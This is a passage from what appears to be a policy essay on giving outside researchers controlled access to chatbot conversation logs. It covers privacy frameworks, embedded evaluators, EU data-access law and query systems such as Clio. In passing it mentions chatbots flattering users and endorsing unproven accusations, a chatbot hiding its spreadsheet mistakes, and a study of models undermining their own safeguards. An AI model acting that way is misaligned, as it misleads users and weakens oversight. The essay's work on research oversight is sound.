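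Synthetic data is best suited to training classifiers. A detector for common kinds of harassment needs many varied examples, and it matters little whether a real person wrote them. The lab or outside researchers can label the texts after generating them. The poor scores on specialist text suggest keeping a test set of real messages inside the lab, to check whether a detector trained on synthetic messages also works on real ones.

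For replay, a lab could discard the artificial replies and have the new model answer the artificial users. This works for single questions on common subjects. Longer exchanges are harder because the user's second message responds to a reply that the new model never gave. Existing methods have also mostly produced texts of a few hundred words. A lab would also need to check whether models recognise the artificial conversations as tests, as Williams and colleagues did with real ones.

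Synthetic conversations are a poor way to estimate how often failures occur. A count of endorsed accusations in artificial text partly measures how the generator tends to write. The lab could instead count these accusations in the real logs and publish the total with added noise, which would be more accurate for the same privacy budget. Outsiders who want to check a lab's published figures face a worse problem, because the lab would have produced both the figures and the data for checking them.

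Artificial logs would miss most of the unknown failures researchers are looking for and add failures that never happened. The chatbot that insisted on the wrong earthquake did so with only one user. A generator could invent a similar mistake, but a reader couldn't tell it from a real one. Researchers could still use invented failures as hypotheses if the lab agreed to search its real logs for them, much as the Census Bureau checks a result against its real data.

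Following one user over weeks is the hardest case. The lab would have to treat each person's whole history as one record and generate it as one long text. Either the privacy loss would grow with the length of the text, or the generator would have far fewer examples to learn from, since there are far fewer histories than messages. The Census Bureau's synthetic earnings were already unreliable for changes within a person's life, and earnings are simpler than conversations. An artificial pharmacist might become more suspicious every week, but how quickly she did so, and when the chatbot began to agree with her, would come largely from the generator.

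## Controlled access for vetted researchers

A researcher has to read what the real pharmacist wrote to find out when the chatbot began to agree with her. Economists make similar requests to statistical offices when they need people's actual tax or health records. The offices often grant them controlled access, which requires researchers to work under supervision and take away only results that the office's staff have checked.

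### The Five Safes

Many offices plan controlled access with the Five Safes, a framework that ONS staff developed in 2003 for their own secure laboratory. Tanvi Desai, Felix Ritchie and Richard Welpton gave the standard account in 2016, in *Five Safes: designing data access for research*. The data holder asks five questions:

| | Question | The pharmacist's log |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A study of how chatbots come to endorse accusations, but not market research |
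| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Trained researchers who have signed an agreement and do not know her |
| Safe settings | Does the workplace prevent misuse? | A computer with no internet access and no way to copy files |
| Safe data | How much could the data reveal? | Her name is gone, but her job, shift, twins and town remain |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | A count of similar cases, but perhaps not a quotation |

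Each answer is a matter of degree, and a strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another. Anyone can download a public file and use it for any purpose, so the data themselves have to be very safe. Redaction, noise and synthesis are all meant to make them so. Controlled access relies on strong answers to the other four questions and leaves the data mostly intact.

The framework does not specify how much protection is enough. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts argued in *Not fit for purpose* (2020) that it gives data holders no reason to prefer strong technical measures to weak ones, and that it treats disclosure risk as fixed when the risk grows over time. A lab could answer all five questions with just a signed form and a shared folder. Most of the protection comes from the detailed rules that statistical offices have built around the questions.

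### Inside a research data centre

The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are more than thirty secure rooms, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve banks. A researcher who wants census records first submits a proposal, which must show that the project would benefit the Census Bureau's work. The researcher then passes a background check and swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality. The computers in the room only display work running on a central server. Researchers cannot go online, and they cannot print or save anything to take home. Bureau staff review every result before releasing it. Approval commonly takes months.

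In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers, projects and secure settings separately, with advice from an independent panel. Researchers take a short course and pass a test. Their accreditation lasts five years, so for a second study within that time they need approval only for the project. Many connect from their own offices to a secure server run by ONS or the UK Data Service, the national archive for social research data. Ritchie has long argued that researchers who break the rules mostly do so out of carelessness or for convenience, which is why the course explains the reasons for the rules.

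Output checkers look for results that would reveal something about one person or firm. In 2010 Maurice Brandt and colleagues, from several European statistical offices, proposed four rules of thumb that many settings still use in some form:

- Each cell of a table must describe at least 10 people or firms.
- No cell may hold more than 90 percent of the people in its row or column.
- The largest contributor may not account for more than half of a cell's total.
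- A statistical model must have at least 10 more observations than quantities it estimates.

All four rules would be useful for conversation logs. Suppose a researcher wants to report that 25 night-shift health workers sent 4,000 messages about suspicious colleagues. The cell passes the first rule. But if the pharmacist sent 2,300 of the messages, it fails the third, because someone who knew she was by far the heaviest user could estimate how much she wrote. If 24 of the 25 distrusted a colleague, the result would fail the second rule, because it would be true of nearly the whole group.

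Checkers also have to compare each result with earlier ones. If one paper reports 147 users and another reports 146 after leaving out users with twins, subtraction shows that one user has twins, even though both counts are far above 10. The Census Bureau's rules for its research centres make such subtraction less revealing by requiring rounded counts. Counts below 15 appear only as "fewer than 15", counts from 15 to 99 are rounded to the nearest 10, and counts from 100 to 999 to the nearest 50, so both papers would report 150.

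Ritchie and Mark Elliot argued in 2015 that checkers should treat minimum counts as defaults, because a count of six may be harmless when a count of 60 is not. Regression coefficients rarely reveal anything about one person, so a checker can pass them quickly and spend more time on tables, maximums and graphs that show individual points.

### Public, scientific and secure files

A statistical office can share some data outside a secure room. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, releases microdata in three tiers, and the UK Data Service uses three roughly corresponding tiers.

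| Eurostat | UK Data Service | Who can use it | Where | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use file | Open | Anyone | Anywhere | Heavily reduced |
| Scientific use file | Safeguarded | Researchers who accept a licence; Eurostat also approves their institution and proposal | Their own computers | Partly reduced |
| Secure use file | Controlled | Individually approved researchers | A secure setting | Almost everything except direct identifiers |

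The same survey can appear in more than one tier. The UK's Labour Force Survey has a licensed version that gives broad regions and a secure version that gives much smaller areas. Researchers can write their programs using the licensed version and apply for the secure version only if they need it.

### Clinical notes

Statistical offices have little experience of releasing text, but hospitals have let researchers work with doctors' notes for years. The South London and Maudsley NHS Trust, a large mental health provider, has run a searchable copy of its patient records since about 2008. Like the pharmacist's log, the notes are long and personal, and they mention many other people.

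Andrea Fernandes and colleagues described in 2013 how the trust masks patients' identifying details. Software takes each patient's name, address and similar details from the fields where staff enter them, and replaces them with a row of Zs wherever they appear in the notes. It masked 97.6 percent of these details in a test on 500 notes, and 88.5 percent in a smaller test on other notes. It missed misspelled names, among other things. The trust accepted imperfect masking because researchers work inside its own network, a committee that includes patients considers every project, and staff can audit what each researcher searched for.

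The pharmacist's manager could still recognize her after masking, but would not be in the room where the logs are read. A researcher who has never met her has little reason to work out who she is, and the computer has no internet access, so the researcher could not discreetly search the web for clues.

A Boston hospital releases notes more freely. Its MIMIC collection has over two million notes, and those in the best-known version come mostly from intensive care. Researchers complete a course, sign an agreement and download the de-identified notes, so the arrangement resembles a scientific use file. In 2023 the website that distributes MIMIC warned that sending the records to an ordinary online chatbot would break the agreement. Safety researchers rely heavily on AI graders, so they would need a model that runs inside the secure setting. A lab could easily supply one, but it should agree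 not to read the outside researchers' prompts, which would show what they were looking for.

Results from most research on clinical notes leave the setting as numbers. A program reads the notes and records, for example, whether each patient smokes, and the checker sees only a table. A quotation is harder to clear because it always describes one person and so fails the rule of 10. The checker instead has to judge who might recognise the words, and can't work that out from any count in the file. The rest of the paper can make recognition easier. For example, if the methods section mentions night-shift health workers, and three quotations from "participant 7" mention twins, a town with one bridge and a broken seal, a reader could combine these details and recognise the participant.

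Chat logs add a difficulty that doctors' notes mostly lack, because users paste in text from elsewhere. If the pharmacist asked the chatbot to improve an email to her manager and then sent it, he could identify her from a single quoted sentence. A checker could ask for a paraphrase, combine details from several users, or clear only chatbot text that doesn't repeat the user's words. Before clearing a quotation, the lab could also have a search agent try to identify the speaker and a second person review the result. These steps take far longer than checking a table, so a secure setting for conversations would probably have to limit how many quotations each study may take out.

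### What labs allow outsiders to see

AI labs have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

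A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

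Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams | Selected models, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts from training and test runs |
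| What the lab can remove | Sensitive information in set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Can the assessor disclose the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not given them the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

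Neither company is known to have said whether its assessors may read users' conversations. The materials they have described mostly concern models, and include test results, training runs and the behaviour of AI systems that staff use internally. For METR's first assessment at Anthropic, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists interviews and data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. Some user conversations might reach assessors indirectly, because OpenAI trains on chats from users who allow it and Apollo will see relevant training data. But none of the announced projects studies how chatbots treat their users.

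The redaction terms would have to change to suit such a study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

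An output checker at a statistical office removes results to protect the people in the data. Anthropic's reviewers were protecting the company's technical advantage, which may be reasonable but is a different job. If the same reviewer did both jobs for a study of conversations, readers could not tell whether a missing result would have exposed the pharmacist or embarrassed the lab. A lab should have separate people check for privacy and for trade secrets, and let researchers publish how many results each group removed.

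### Access under EU law

European researchers may soon be able to request data from OpenAI without its invitation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in this group, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and must comply with these duties by January 2027.

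Article 40(4) of the act gives vetted researchers access to data that a company has not published. It works like this:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, or how well the company is reducing them.
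2. If they qualify, the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which is Ireland for OpenAI, sends the company a request.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the researchers' need.
4. The regulator decides. It can require researchers to use a secure setting, and they must publish their results free of charge.

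Whether this reaches ordinary chats is an open question. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users, while most people know ChatGPT as a chat service that does not necessarily search the web. It compares ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. Even supporters of designation had relied on the search function. Six months before the decision, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that ChatGPT fits the legal category once that function is considered separately from its other features.

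However, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could include the chat function. That seems plausible, since the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches first. Even if the risk assessment covers the chats, a regulator must still decide that letting researchers read them is necessary and proportionate.

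The boundary could split the pharmacist's log. If she lived in the EU and in the third week the chatbot looked up how to report drug theft, a researcher could make a good case that this exchange was covered. The exchanges from the two weeks in which the chatbot came to agree with her might not be covered, though the researcher would need them more.

Access also depends on a study's purpose. The act's systemic risks include harm to mental well-being, public health and minors, so research on delusions or self-harm has a clear case for access. Research on a chatbot that hides its spreadsheet mistakes would be harder to justify. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly accessible data, but that does not include private conversations.

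Nobody can test any of this on ChatGPT until the duties apply. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. In a first request to OpenAI, researchers should probably ask for conversations in which the chatbot searched the web. They would request labels for most of these conversations and supervised access to the text of a small sample.

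### Where the pharmacist's log belongs

A lab that adopted the three tiers could split a study across them, because the text of the logs needs much more protection than most of what researchers produce from it.

| Item | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly count of endorsed accusations among all users | Public | Many people in each count and no text |
| Definitions and instructions for the AI grader | Public | Nothing from users, if the examples are invented |
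| One row per conversation, with a broad topic, its length in bands and the grader's verdict | Scientific | No text, but a rare combination could stand out |
| Single messages with names masked and details generalised | Scientific | Enough to train a classifier, but an acquaintance might recognise one |
| The full three weeks with names masked | Secure | Anyone who knows her could identify her |
| A new model's replies to her messages | Secure | The replies repeat what she wrote |
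| A classifier trained on her messages | Secure until tested | It may have memorised passages |
| Quotations from the log | Secure until checked | Each describes one person |
| The key that connects her account to the log | Not released | Researchers can follow her with a random code |

A lab that let researchers export a model trained on secure logs, such as a classifier, could be exporting parts of the logs. This risk is easy to overlook because a classifier looks like a finished result. In 2022, British researchers in the GRAIMATTER project recommended that secure settings test trained models for leaks before releasing them.

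Keeping the secure tier on the lab's own computers also avoids making more copies of the conversations. A small nonprofit should not have to defend a copy of millions of private conversations. METR (2026), for example, reported two security incidents that it considers near-misses. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident.

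### Who chooses the examiners

A lab that picks its own examiners may pick friendly ones, or end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has close social ties to Anthropic's staff, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

METR has described facing similar pressures. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared information about AI systems they used internally. Each company could withdraw at any point before approving its information for publication, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. METR stands by its conclusions, but wrote that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither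 solidly defensible nor very relevant.

The terms have since improved. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required the company to approve the published post. METR made no changes it considered problematic, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Anthropic now has no veto over METR's findings, and METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, another of its evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The company has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators.

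These changes let the examiners publish more freely, but the lab still chooses who they are. In 2023, Michael Wagner, the independent observer of a large study of Facebook and the 2020 US election, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the company's staff controlled the raw data. The British panel and Article 40 are better models because someone other than the company's managers decides which researchers qualify. A lab could voluntarily let an outside panel approve researchers and agree to accept its decisions for a fixed number of years.

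Researchers also need to be able to verify the data they are given. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. A researcher in Italy had noticed that the figures did not match others the company had published. Outside researchers should therefore draw the random sample of conversations themselves from a complete list of conversation codes, and be able to check the list's totals against the lab's published figures.

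### Small teams and slow approvals

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 working hours. Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 users, who had exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each. At five seconds a message, reading one person's log takes nearly 29 hours, so METR's team could have read about 38 such logs in those 1,100 hours.

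AI graders can find passages worth reading, but people still have to check those passages, and a handful of assessors cannot cover every kind of failure. Britain's secure settings serve thousands of accredited researchers, many of whom ask questions that the data holder would not have thought of. A lab could begin with a few teams, but to get the same benefit it would need a permanent service with its own trainers and output checkers. The same staff could also run systems that answer researchers' questions without showing them any text.

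Slow approval does more harm in AI research than in economics. An economist can wait six months for tax records from 2019, but in that time a lab may have replaced the model being studied. A lab could avoid most of the delay by accrediting researchers in advance and approving common kinds of study as a group, so that an accredited researcher could start within days of a new model's release. Delay matters less for research on slow drift, since the pharmacist's case would be worth understanding even if her chatbot had been retired.

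### Repeating a result

Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could check, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

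Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public. A lab could often agree to publish benchmark scores or training methods, but it cannot publish the pharmacist's log, even if that would help other researchers. Economists have found ways to check work on confidential data without publishing the data. In France, the certification agency cascad sends a reviewer into the secure setting to rerun the original program, then certifies whether it reproduces the published numbers. Another accredited team can also apply for the same records and try a different analysis.

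Other teams cannot yet repeat studies by embedded assessors such as METR or Apollo, because they cannot apply for access to the same material. A lab that wanted outsiders to repeat a study would have to keep the exact sample, the grader's instructions and the version of the grader that the first team used. For a replay study, the lab would also have to keep the tested model available after withdrawing it from public use.

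## Queries answered without showing the conversations

Supervised reading takes so much staff time that a lab could offer it to only a few teams. Statistical offices handle many simpler questions through remote analysis systems instead. A researcher submits a question, a computer runs the analysis on the confidential records, and the researcher sees only the result.

One of the best-known query systems is TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) runs for its census and surveys. Users choose rows, columns and an area from menus, for example occupation by age in one town, and the system builds the table from individual records. Nobody at the ABS checks each table before the user sees it, so the protection has to work automatically on every table users might request.

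### Two counts that isolate one person

Suppose an AI lab built such a system for its logs and refused to report any count below 10. The pharmacist's manager asks how many night-shift pharmacy workers in the region told the chatbot that they suspected a colleague, and gets 41. He asks again, leaving out anyone with twins, and gets 40. Both counts are well above the minimum. But he knows that the pharmacist is the only night-shift pharmacy worker in the region with twins, so he can tell that she suspects a colleague.

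Statisticians call this a differencing attack. Output checkers look for it, but an automatic system may get thousands of requests, and one person can open several accounts.

Fresh noise on every answer would average out if the manager kept repeating both questions, and a differential privacy budget would eventually run out. The ABS wanted to keep answering, and in 2005 its statisticians Bruce Fraser and Janice Wooton proposed what is now called the cell-key method:

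1. The office gives every record a permanent random number, the record key.
2. When someone asks for a count, the system adds up the keys of everyone counted and keeps only the last few digits. This is the cell key.
3. A fixed table lists how much to add or subtract for each cell key.

The same group of people always has the same cell key, so it always gets the same noise, no matter how often someone asks about it or how they word the question.

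Suppose keys have two digits. The system subtracts 2 for cell keys from 0 to 9, subtracts 1 for 10 to 29, changes nothing for 30 to 69, adds 1 for 70 to 89, and adds 2 for 90 to 99. The pharmacist's own key is 58.

| Group | True count | Cell key | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who suspects a colleague | 41 | 12 | −1 | 40 |
| The same, without anyone who has twins | 40 | 54 | 0 | 40 |

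The manager subtracts and gets zero, and asking again will not change that.

He was unlucky, though. If the pharmacist had not suspected anyone, leaving out people with twins would have removed nobody, and the two answers would have been identical. So if the answers differ, he knows that she is in the first group. If she is in it, the answers match under these settings only when the second noise value is exactly one higher than the first. The chance of that is (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 20 percent. The other 80 percent of the time, he would find out. The method hides how many people two groups differ by, but it often reveals that they differ. A lab would also have to keep rare details, such as having twins, off the menus.

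Hassan Asghar and Dali Kaafar described another weakness in 2020. An intruder can ask how many men and how many women are in a group and add the two answers, then repeat this with other splits, such as people over and under 40. The true total is 41 every time, but each split produces different noise. In the example above, the average of 100 such totals would almost always round to 41. Offices still find the method useful, and ONS combined it with record swapping for the 2021 census of England and Wales.

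### How Clio turns conversations into counts

TableBuilder needs columns to count, and a conversation has none. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to create them with language models. It works like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. The instructions tell it to leave out private information. Ordinary software fills in simple facts, such as the number of messages.
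2. Software groups answers with similar meanings into clusters.
3. The system drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. A model sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

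A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, by the paper's estimate. The system might summarize the pharmacist's log as "help documenting suspected theft by a colleague" and group it with several hundred other conversations under "advise on workplace misconduct". The first step would probably remove the references to her town and her twins.

Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply *k*-anonymity or differential privacy because the output is free text. They relied on several overlapping safeguards and tested the results.

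Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3 percent of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct subject out of 20, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. It assigned 84 percent of artificial conversations about harmful subjects correctly.

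To measure leakage, the team ran 5,000 real conversations through the system and scored each stage's output for private information, meaning anything that could identify a person, a small group or a small organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. The amount fell from stage to stage, and none of the final clusters contained any. This is encouraging, but a run of this size could easily miss a kind of leak that happens once in a million conversations.

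### What Anthropic's own staff can see

For investigations, Anthropic's safety staff use a less restricted version of the system that has no minimum cluster size or final privacy check and lets them trace results back to accounts. They used it to find a network of automated accounts that was producing search-engine spam with Claude, although no single conversation broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system finds only patterns that many conversations share, so it is not useful for rare behaviour, even when one case could do great harm.

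Researchers can use such queries to study common failures. Anthropic studied the advice people sought in a sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026, and looked for situations in which Claude was more likely to flatter users or give in to them. It then used those situations to write artificial training conversations about relationships. Its next model, Opus 4.7, gave in about half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship advice. In another study, Anthropic found that conversations that might weaken a user's judgement were becoming more common, and that users tended to like them at the time. The pharmacist's log could be one of these conversations, and researchers can track the trend without reading her words.

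### Three outside teams

Anthropic chose the questions in both studies. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a pilot in which three outside teams chose their own questions. By then, Anthropic had renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights.

| Team | Question | Data | Early finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | How do people work with AI, and where does it go wrong? | 249,834 chats with Claude | People mostly direct the work themselves |
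| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How do people feel while using Claude, and how does that relate to what it does? | About 250,000 chats with Claude | Users push back more when Claude refuses or disagrees |
| METR | How much time do coding agents save, and does this grow with newer models? | About 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, a programming agent | Newer models seem to save more |

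The teams saw none of the conversations in Anthropic's logs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. After legal and privacy reviews, Anthropic ran the final questions on its own logs, and its staff read every cluster description before sharing it. The teams then had about 60 days to write up their results.

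The contracts let Anthropic object on only four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The teams could publish unflattering findings, but Anthropic kept the final decision about which data to share. It removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of each team's open-ended clusters and told the teams why. Most of these clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Withholding such descriptions from the public is sensible, but it would leave a serious gap for a team studying those safeguards.

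Anthropic has also released the data the teams received, so others can repeat the analysis, though not the labelling. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Anthropic's economists, examined a question that overlaps with METR's, using some 400,000 sessions. Readers can compare the answers when METR finishes.

### What the Stanford team found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published the fullest results so far in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They wrote 17 sets of labels covering, for example, how much was at stake and who was in charge. The user led and Claude assisted in 72 percent of conversations. About half of conversations contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down. The most common cause, in 42 percent of these cases, was a vague request that Claude misunderstood.

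They also found that 56 percent of tasks were hard to undo, affected other people or had a large impact in some other way. Anthropic's post overstates this as over half of conversations. The 56 percent excludes the 34 percent of conversations that had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37 percent.

Shao and colleagues found that people mainly reworked Claude's output in 60 percent of conversations with "consequential" stakes, but in only 52 percent of those with "high" stakes. The share in which people mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 percent. The researchers worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But someone who asks for an explanation of a contract may be checking it carefully, or may be unable to judge it. A researcher could tell these cases apart by reading fifty of the conversations, but the Stanford team had only the percentages,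 a limitation they acknowledge.

### The privacy audit

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks they could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program because the cluster's description had kept some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

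The appendix also acknowledges that people can work out some of the withheld counts by the same kind of subtraction the manager used. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70 percent with low frustration and 29 percent with medium, the remaining conversation must be high. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it exposes someone, which seems reasonable while clusters are broad and each study draws a new random sample. Subtraction would be more dangerous if studies followed the same users from month to month, and Anthropic says it would reconsider in that case.

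The audit is better evidence than Anthropic's internal tests, because outsiders with good tools and full knowledge of how the system works tried to break it. But Anthropic assumes an attacker who knows only what a member of the public could find out, and the pharmacist's manager knows more. He would still learn little from a cluster of several hundred people, but a narrow cluster about pharmacies might be enough for him to identify the pharmacist.

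### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI used a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published in 2025. Automated classifiers labelled messages from about a million conversations, and nobody on the research team read the messages. To compare usage with people's jobs and education, the team used a secure setting that released results only for groups of at least 100 users. They found that by mid-2025 more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work. When tested against human readers on WildChat, the classifiers did well at recognising work-related messages but poorly at judging whether the user was satisfied.

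Microsoft set a higher minimum: Hicke and Tomlinson reported figures only for groups of more than 200 Copilot users. A high minimum makes each figure less revealing, but it would not stop differencing in a system that answers questions freely, because someone could still subtract the figure for 240 users from the figure for the same users plus one more. The minimum works for Microsoft because the researchers published a fixed set of results and outsiders could not request others.

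Urania, which Daogao Liu and colleagues at Google introduced in 2025, adds the formal privacy guarantee that Clio lacks. It groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method and has a model pick a few keywords from each conversation. It then counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the common keywords. A model writes each cluster's description from those keywords alone.

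Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own imitation of Clio. With a tighter privacy budget, Urania covered fewer topics, and in less detail. An attack designed to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data scored 0.58 against the imitation and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The measured gain in privacy was small because both scores were low, but Urania's privacy guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Surprisingly, AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions in up to 70 percent of comparisons, perhaps because common keywords produce clear, general summaries. Such summaries may still be of little use to safety researchers, since "workplace advice" clearly describes the pharmacist's conversations but leaves out everything that went wrong.

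### Mistakes that nobody can read

A small error rate in the labels can ruin an estimate of a rare failure. Suppose the chatbot endorses an unproven accusation in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, or 250 times in a sample of 250,000. A grader catches 90 percent of these cases but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations. It reports about 225 real cases and 2,500 false ones, so the published rate is about 11 times too high. Anyone who read 200 of the flagged conversations would see the problem, because only about 17 would be real cases, but the outside teams in the pilot had no way to read them.

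Anthropic warns that when asked what Claude did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation, however small, unless it can answer "nothing notable". It also warns that cluster titles exaggerate. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user may become "uncritical sycophancy". One of Oxford's questions produced such misleading clusters that Anthropic withheld all the results for that question. Anthropic advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is. It also says that nobody should cite the 2024 accuracy figures to support labels for Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, because the tests covered only topics.

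The lab's own model may also repeat its mistakes when it grades logs. If the pharmacist's story persuaded Claude during their conversation, it may persuade Claude again during grading, and Claude may record that it gave her sensible support. The Oxford results could also be distorted, because the same model judged both how Claude behaved and how the user felt, so a hostile tone on one side may have influenced its label for the other.

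The system would also hide the pharmacist's case because it labels each conversation separately and assigns it to a single cluster. Fifteen conversations over three weeks would become unconnected entries, each of which might look reasonable by itself, and a random sample would probably include at most one of them.

### Checking the labels

The usual remedy is to test a grader on public conversations first. Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each set of labels, and a small Claude model agreed with them only 56 percent of the time. They rewrote the model's instructions until it got all ten right. This improved the labels, but they tested the final instructions on the same conversations they had used to revise them. Even on ten new conversations, a grader that is wrong one time in ten would get a perfect score about 35 percent of the time.

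Reading conversations can also change how researchers interpret a label. Hicke and Tomlinson had a model judge whether users had completed their tasks. It agreed with two human readers on only 52 and 39 percent of a test sample, and the readers agreed with each other on only 62 percent. When people looked at WildChat conversations that the model had marked incomplete, they found many in which the user had no real task and had typed only "Hi". The researchers then treated the label as a sign of how concrete a request was. Without access to the text, they might have reported that the chatbot was failing these users.

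Some questions in the pilot worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, where casual and creative use is less common. Anthropic's researchers address this problem by rewording a question many times over several weeks. Outside researchers could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

Donated logs would be a better test. Volunteers could give researchers their recent conversations with the same chatbot, including long histories. The researchers would run the lab's exact grader on them and read every disagreement. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) shows how useful such access can be. METR suspected that its software was mistaking messages written by an AI agent for messages typed by a person, so it checked 100 such messages from its most advanced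 user and found no obvious errors. It could not check the Claude Code data in the pilot this way.

Volunteers are unlikely to supply enough examples of a rare failure, so a lab could also mix a few hundred invented conversations containing known failures into the real ones and report how many the grader caught. This would measure how often the grader misses failures, which nobody can learn from the flagged conversations alone. The lab could also run a second grader, from another company, on its own computers and publish how often the two graders disagreed.

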